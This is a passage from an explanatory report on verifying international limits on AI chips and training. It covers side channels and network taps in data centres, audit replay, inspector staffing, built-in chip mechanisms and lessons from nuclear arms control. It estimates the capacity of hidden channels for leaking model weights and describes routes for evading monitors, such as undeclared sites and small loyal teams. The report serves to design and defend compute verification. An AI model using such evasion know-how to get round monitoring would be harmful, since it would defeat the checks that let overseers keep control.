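Servers can also leak data through radio waves, power lines and other physical signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to limit these leaks to a few thousand bits per second. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, but the estimate comes from a three-week study rather than a test.

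The table combines this limit with the gateway estimates for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send a model of 1 terabyte | Time to send 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small variations in a model's answers | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days | Under a millisecond |
| Physical signals, assuming 5,000 bits per second get through | 5,000 bits per second | 51 years | 1.6 seconds |
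| Number of packets in each hundredth of a second on one link, before countermeasures | 1,900 bits per second | 130 years | 4 seconds |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits per day | 18 million years | 6 days |

The first row is a worst case in which the host controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. Still, a system meant to catch secret training can't be allowed to leak a whole model in a weekend.

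Exact reproduction would close this channel, and it looks achievable. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates an accelerator's rounding for a 4-billion-parameter model. It needs a record of the hardware type, the weights, the software, how the host divided the work among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya's program is a proof of concept, and he hasn't tried to make it fast. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published in 2026 to make a large model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

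*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a method that works even when the auditor can't reproduce the host's output exactly. The auditor measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token the host sent. A token that had probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with a 99% probability carries about 0.015 bits and one with a 50% probability carries a full bit. The total across all tokens is an upper limit on how much hidden information the answers could contain.

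Even the slowest channel can carry a short but valuable result. A host could secretly compare fifty training methods and send out the number of the best one in six bits. No realistic limit on leakage prevents that, so the inspector also has to account for how the chips are used. If audits show that declared work used 95% of a cluster's capacity, at most 5% was available for anything else.

An inspector could also fill a server's spare memory with random data, so that none is left for hidden work, and ask for pieces back at short notice to check that the data is still there. A server can read its own memory in under 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has shown that a monitor on the network can detect the difference.

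### Training is harder to audit

The hospital's request is a fairly easy case, because a few hundred accelerators can run the model and the traffic across their boundary is mostly text. Training can occupy an entire cluster, and the chips exchange intermediate results at much higher speeds. The inspector could put the boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the internal links and record random samples of the traffic. Engineers are still studying whether passive splitters work well enough at those speeds.

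Replaying the training would also be slow. Suppose one step takes 100,000 accelerators ten seconds. An audit cluster with 72 accelerators of the same kind would need almost four hours to repeat it. If the host saved the model's state only once every 100 steps, checking everything between two saved copies would take 16 days. Saving more often or using a larger audit cluster would help, but a larger cluster would be harder to guard.

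Training across several small sites would be even harder to verify, because each site would need its own taps and guards, and the links between sites would carry far more data than a customer's request does.

### The guards

Cankaya's design replaces trust in chips with physical security. Someone has to continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which equipment they touch and whether the cables are still in place. This would be demanding even if the operator were honest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, and a technician would come in with spare parts for many of them.

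The United States had about 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, and posting that many at each of 1,000 data centres would take about 30,000 people. At the top of the pay range for international inspectors, their salaries would total $3.9 billion a year, about 1% of the price of 10 million H100s. Governments could afford that, but recruiting 30,000 people whom both sides trust would be much harder. Cameras and sensors would reduce the number of inspectors needed, though someone would have to check that equipment too.

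The audit rooms need even better protection against leaks than the host's servers. A leak of a few thousand bits per second from the servers may be tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in the audit rooms, where the inspector's own programmable computers handle the host's secrets. Each room might hold only three racks, so guards could concentrate on a small space.

The equipment itself looks affordable. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The gateway paper estimates that storing a year's outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would take about 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost. This estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the actual cost could be much lower.

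None of this equipment would detect a data centre that the host never declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their design, while Harack and colleagues suggest using intelligence work and electricity records to find such sites.

### The case for building mechanisms into chips

The need for so many guards is a good argument for building the mechanism into the chip. A built-in mechanism stays with the chip when someone moves it, whereas a network tap can't monitor hardware that has left the building. With tens of millions of chips in use, building it in could save a lot of work.

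Even a chip that both sides trust wouldn't remove the need for inspectors. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that guarantee processors would still require oversight of production and a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for violations.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a way to do without a processor that everyone trusts. Two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The comparison in Cankaya's audit room is similar but on a much larger scale. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so one bloc's enclosure might be placed inside the other's. Cankaya avoids that problem by putting guards around the equipment,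 which costs more but uses methods inspectors already know.

Separate equipment would also be much faster to develop. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new mechanisms inside chips. They estimated in 2025 that rules for computation in data centres weren't yet verifiable but could be after five years of serious effort.

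Built-in mechanisms are hardest to replace for enforcement. Cankaya's system can reveal a violation but can't stop one. A host that decided to leave the agreement could disconnect the taps and keep using its chips, though the inspector would know immediately. Chips that needed regular licences, however, would stop working when the last one expired.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial substitute, in which equipment encrypts a newly trained model with keys from both sides. The host can't use the model until the inspector is satisfied and releases its key. A host that withdrew would lose the model but could train another on the same chips.

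However, enforcement also requires the most trust. A flaw in a monitor can produce a false record, whereas a flaw in a licensing system could let a rival shut down a country's AI chips, as China feared with the H20. For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie reject letting one bloc design the guarantee processors for another's chips. An agreement probably needs a mutually trusted chip if it has to keep chips switched off after the inspectors have left, but probably not if it relies on detecting violations and inspectors can find and guard the data centres.

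## Which lessons from arms control still hold for AI chips?

An agreement that relies on detecting violations would resemble most nuclear treaties. The IAEA can't switch off a reactor. It can report a state it suspects of violations to the UN Security Council, but other governments decide what to do. Baker reviewed how well such arrangements have worked, and his history provides much of the evidence about which lessons could carry over to AI chips.

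### Detection instead of prevention

A host is alone with its chips for most of the year, so no protection will withstand every attack. Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware, and sorts attackers into three groups. A company avoiding licence costs will mostly attack software, which existing protections can handle in principle. A well-funded private group could also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage to corrupt a licence check. A state can open chips and rewire circuits with an ion beam.

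Protection is good enough against the first two groups if breaking it costs more than complying. Against a state, it only has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence an inspector can find later. Ansari thinks even a state couldn't afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a hidden function built into every chip in a production run.

Settling for evidence makes sense if the fear of being caught deters the host. Cryptographers call a party that cheats only when it expects to get away with it a covert adversary. Let G be the host's gain from cheating, C its loss if someone catches it, and p the chance of that. If the host keeps the gain even when caught, cheating doesn't pay when

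pC > G.

If the inspector catches the host early enough to deny it the gain, the condition becomes

pC > (1 − p)G.

When p is 90%, the penalty has to exceed 1.11 times the gain in the first case but only 0.11 times the gain in the second, so a penalty one-tenth as large is enough if the host is caught in time.

The IAEA inspects sites every month, three months or year, depending on how quickly the material there could be made into a weapon. It aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. According to Baker, in about fifty years no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the IAEA's standard agreements.

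That record depended partly on having time to respond. A state that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, whereas a finished AI model is ready to use and easy to copy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detection once the model is finished provides "information, not a warning". Frequent checks therefore matter more than highly reliable ones. Suppose a prohibited training run lasts four months. If monthly checks each have an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the first three have an 87.5% chance of catching it. A single surprise inspection each year, with a 90% chance of recognising a run in progress, would have only a 30% chance.

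Deterrence also requires someone to impose the penalty, because even perfect detection won't deter anyone if the penalty is close to zero. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. More recently, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had processed, but the country still built nuclear weapons.

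Better monitoring wouldn't resolve this objection. Daley's partial remedy is to agree on graduated penalties in advance, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Governments are more likely to impose a modest penalty than to abandon a treaty over one violation. But if a host thinks that winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly, the gain may exceed any penalty. Daley accepts this and limits his argument to states that don't expect a small lead to last.

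### Six ways to catch the same violation

IAEA inspectors measure many containers roughly to catch a state that has emptied a few of them. They also measure a small random sample precisely to catch a state that has taken a little from each. The network that monitors for nuclear tests uses four types of sensor across about 300 stations, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to AI with six layers of verification:

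| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips check their own software and log traces of their work | The most detailed view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
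| Analogue sensors | Power meters help estimate the total computation, while trusted computers repeat some declared work to see whether the amounts agree | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
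| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | A state may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Until the three technical layers are ready, verification would have to depend mostly on the three that rely on people.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But if the three technical layers cover only declared data centres, a host can avoid them by using a hidden one, and the chance falls to 88%. The other three layers could also fail together if the host kept the project to a small, loyal team. If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one person does so is 92%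 with 500 people but about 10% with 20.

The lesson of using several layers of verification still holds, but negotiators should count only the layers that a host would have to defeat separately. Nuclear inspectors had an advantage because a seal, a scale and a radiation detector fail for different reasons. AI monitoring devices may share a supplier or a cryptographic method, so they could fail together. Whistleblowers may face much greater danger in one country than in the other, though Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect them from state suppression.

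### Hidden sites

The IAEA's worst failures were at places it had no routine right to visit. Its standard agreements, drafted in the early 1970s, covered the nuclear sites that states declared. Experts have suggested that negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to report secret sites, or thought most states couldn't build a complete secret programme. The negotiators also considered wider access politically unacceptable.

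Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under these agreements. Iraq nearly obtained a weapon and did some of the work in buildings next to declared ones. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Libya later disclosed at least part of its own programme.

The IAEA gained wider inspection powers in response to Iraq's nuclear programme, so those powers played no part in exposing it. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement from 1997, lets the IAEA ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker finds that this has worked so far but has had only one serious test, in Iran. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites there, and the government struggled to explain them. National intelligence agencies had tipped off the IAEA about at least some of those sites.

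Inspectors looking for AI chips won't have anything like those particles. They could look for heat with infrared cameras or study electricity records. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a hidden site with the 10,000 chips from the earlier sampling example would draw 14 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. But advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium does, so inspectors could trace new ones from the factory.

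The lesson therefore still holds for AI chips, but verifiers would rely more on supply records and intelligence. An AI agreement should include access to suspected sites from the beginning, because the IAEA had to ask each state to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and many still hadn't done so by the time of Baker's review.

### Starting small

Adding verification powers later has worked in other cases. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and finally undeclared ones. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for the SALT I agreements of 1972, so both sides relied on satellites and other intelligence. The INF Treaty later introduced inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START extended them to the more important long-range ones. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would once have considered short-notice inspections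 an "inadmissible" infringement of sovereignty.

This growth was slow. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards system in 1961, 36 years before the Additional Protocol. If a new chip generation came out every year, an AI agreement that developed at that speed would have to cope with 36 of them.

A limited agreement can also stay limited. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. More than sixty years later, the comprehensive ban still isn't in force, because it needs ratification by 44 specific countries and some have refused. The ban's sensor network went ahead anyway, because it didn't need the treaty to be in force. At the IAEA, changes that needed only a majority vote likewise came years sooner than those that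 each country had to ratify.

An AI agreement could start by counting chips in the largest data centres, provided that a joint body could add new verification methods without another treaty. Hosts may resist such an open-ended power, and would probably find it easier to accept a list of later steps, each with an agreed trigger. Access to undeclared sites shouldn't wait, though, because a host could use them to evade the agreement from the first day.

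Ansari recommends starting with domestic regulation, then bilateral agreements, then a multilateral treaty, and says nuclear governance developed in a similar order. The dates don't fit that order very well. Mayhew and colleagues record that the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the bilateral SALT I agreements. The nuclear record therefore doesn't rule out an early multilateral agreement on AI.

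### Bringing in both sides' engineers

The warhead projects showed that rival laboratories could build a device together, but no treaty used the result. According to Daley, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that did later become part of the test ban's verification system.

Starting early helps because opponents of an agreement can exploit technical doubts once negotiations begin. In the test-ban debate, one question was whether a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but how much it helped a cheater depended on the geology, how the cavity was built and how well it contained the explosion. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater, while supporters emphasised how hard muffling would be to carry out. Joint tests can narrow the range of plausible assumptions, though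 they can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

Two decades is too long for AI, so Daley suggests short, repeated exercises that measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. These could begin as separate national projects or unofficial ones, before governments commit to a treaty. He also wants participants to agree in advance which attacks to test, disclose who is paying and have independent groups repeat the work.

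Finding impartial engineers may be harder for AI chips than it was for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes did. A chip company's staff might exaggerate the difficulty of a mechanism the company doesn't want to build. This is another reason to work together on separate monitors rather than on the chips themselves.

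### When a reading looks wrong

The IAEA responds to unexplained findings in steps. It first asks the state for clarification. It can then request more information, repeat its measurements or ask for a special inspection, and sometimes the operator has to stop part of a plant for a recount. If the agency cannot verify compliance, it can report the state without proving a violation. Baker finds that in practice it reports only fairly clear and serious cases.

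This procedure can be very slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol.

A procedure for resolving disputes doesn't guarantee agreement. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile the treaty banned. The treaty's joint commission couldn't resolve each side's accusations against the other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise concerns early and, where possible, in private, because positions become fixed once accusations are public.

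Private talks would also help with a suspicious data centre, but not with routine faults across millions of chips and monitors. Those faults need deadlines and a rule for what happens when the host misses them. For example, the host might have two days to explain a missing record and a week to let inspectors examine the chips. If it missed a deadline, the computing power of those chips would count towards the limit on unmonitored capacity that an agreement needs anyway. Penalties would start when the total passed the limit, whether the cause was cheating or poor maintenance, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent.

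### Is nuclear arms control the right comparison?

In 2023, Baker described his view as "qualified optimism". He listed the objections that negotiators had raised to nuclear inspections, such as lost secrets, cost and a lack of legal authority. For each one, he looked for a nuclear system that had faced the same problem to a similar or greater degree and still succeeded. On secrecy, for example, Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. On cost, his rough estimates for chip inspections were comparable to what states already pay.

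His optimism depends on governments setting up an initial system that is easy to strengthen, and on engineers developing the secure, affordable chip checks mentioned earlier.

Checking chips is the harder precondition. Baker says nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent to verification that depends on software or hardware, so his argument leaves open whether anyone can build a trustworthy chip mechanism. It does show that secrecy, cost and missing legal powers probably wouldn't prevent an agreement if someone built one.

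The treaty record he relies on is also less reassuring than it looks. The strongest system of each type has no known major failure, but few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under one. Successful cheating might also remain secret, although Baker points out that states with new nuclear weapons usually want others to know.

Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison altogether. They argue that nuclear treaties count weapons and cap their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. Their alternative is to deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section on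 counting and capping.)

Dodge and Hochberg's point about general use is a strong objection to any treaty that tries to ban harmful applications by counting chips. It is a weaker objection to a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips whatever the model is for. Nuclear safeguards also cover equipment with peaceful uses, since the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. And although Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time can't be inspected or capped, their own policy depends on tracking chips, because it calls for strict controls on who gets the hardware and who rents it.

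Part of the criticism still holds despite this reply, because a limit on training doesn't cover everything a model can later do. Ansari describes how developers can use a large model to train a smaller one, or improve a model's answers by giving it more computation after training.

The risk that one side will comply while the other cheats is a good argument against an unverified promise. Its strength against a verified agreement depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating and whether governments would respond.

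Treaty data offer some evidence on when states accept strong verification. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access. Wan, Miars and colleagues did the scoring in April 2026 at a research event at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish institute for nuclear disarmament.

| Agreement | Score |
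|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. But the treaty on biological weapons, which are extremely dangerous, scored very low. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such exceptions better than danger does. They think the top-scoring treaties were strong because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections. For AI, they consider reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events more feasible than deep access to models and data.

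This evidence is only suggestive. The team worked for two days and chose the weights itself. The scores also measure how much verification a treaty requires, not whether it works. The Iran deal fits the explanation poorly, since it ranked fourth even though only Iran had to accept its inspections. Sanctions relief gave Iran a reason to agree. Symmetry between the United States and China would still help, but a state may also accept one-sided inspections if it gets something valuable in return.

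Daley accepts arms control as a guide to method but draws three warnings from it. First, the information that proves compliance often reveals secrets too. A record of chip use, for example, could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Second, better analysis can also improve spying. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Third, governments decide politically how much uncertainty they can accept, as they did when they argued over whether to have three or seven inspections.

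Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads the host to restrict access, which leaves the inspector less certain. Opponents in the inspector's country use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid. His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the host can check exactly what the inspector collects, keeps and passes on. He expects this to slow the cycle but not end it, because no device can control what a rival infers from other sources.

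The IAEA's history shows that this cycle, though plausible, isn't inevitable. An IAEA report from 1998 found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information since 1970. By then, states had begun to accept short-notice visits that they would once have refused. Iraq's secret programme was the main reason for the change, but the agency's record of discretion probably made it easier to accept. An AI inspectorate would start without such a record, which is another reason to begin with information whose leak would do hosts little harm.
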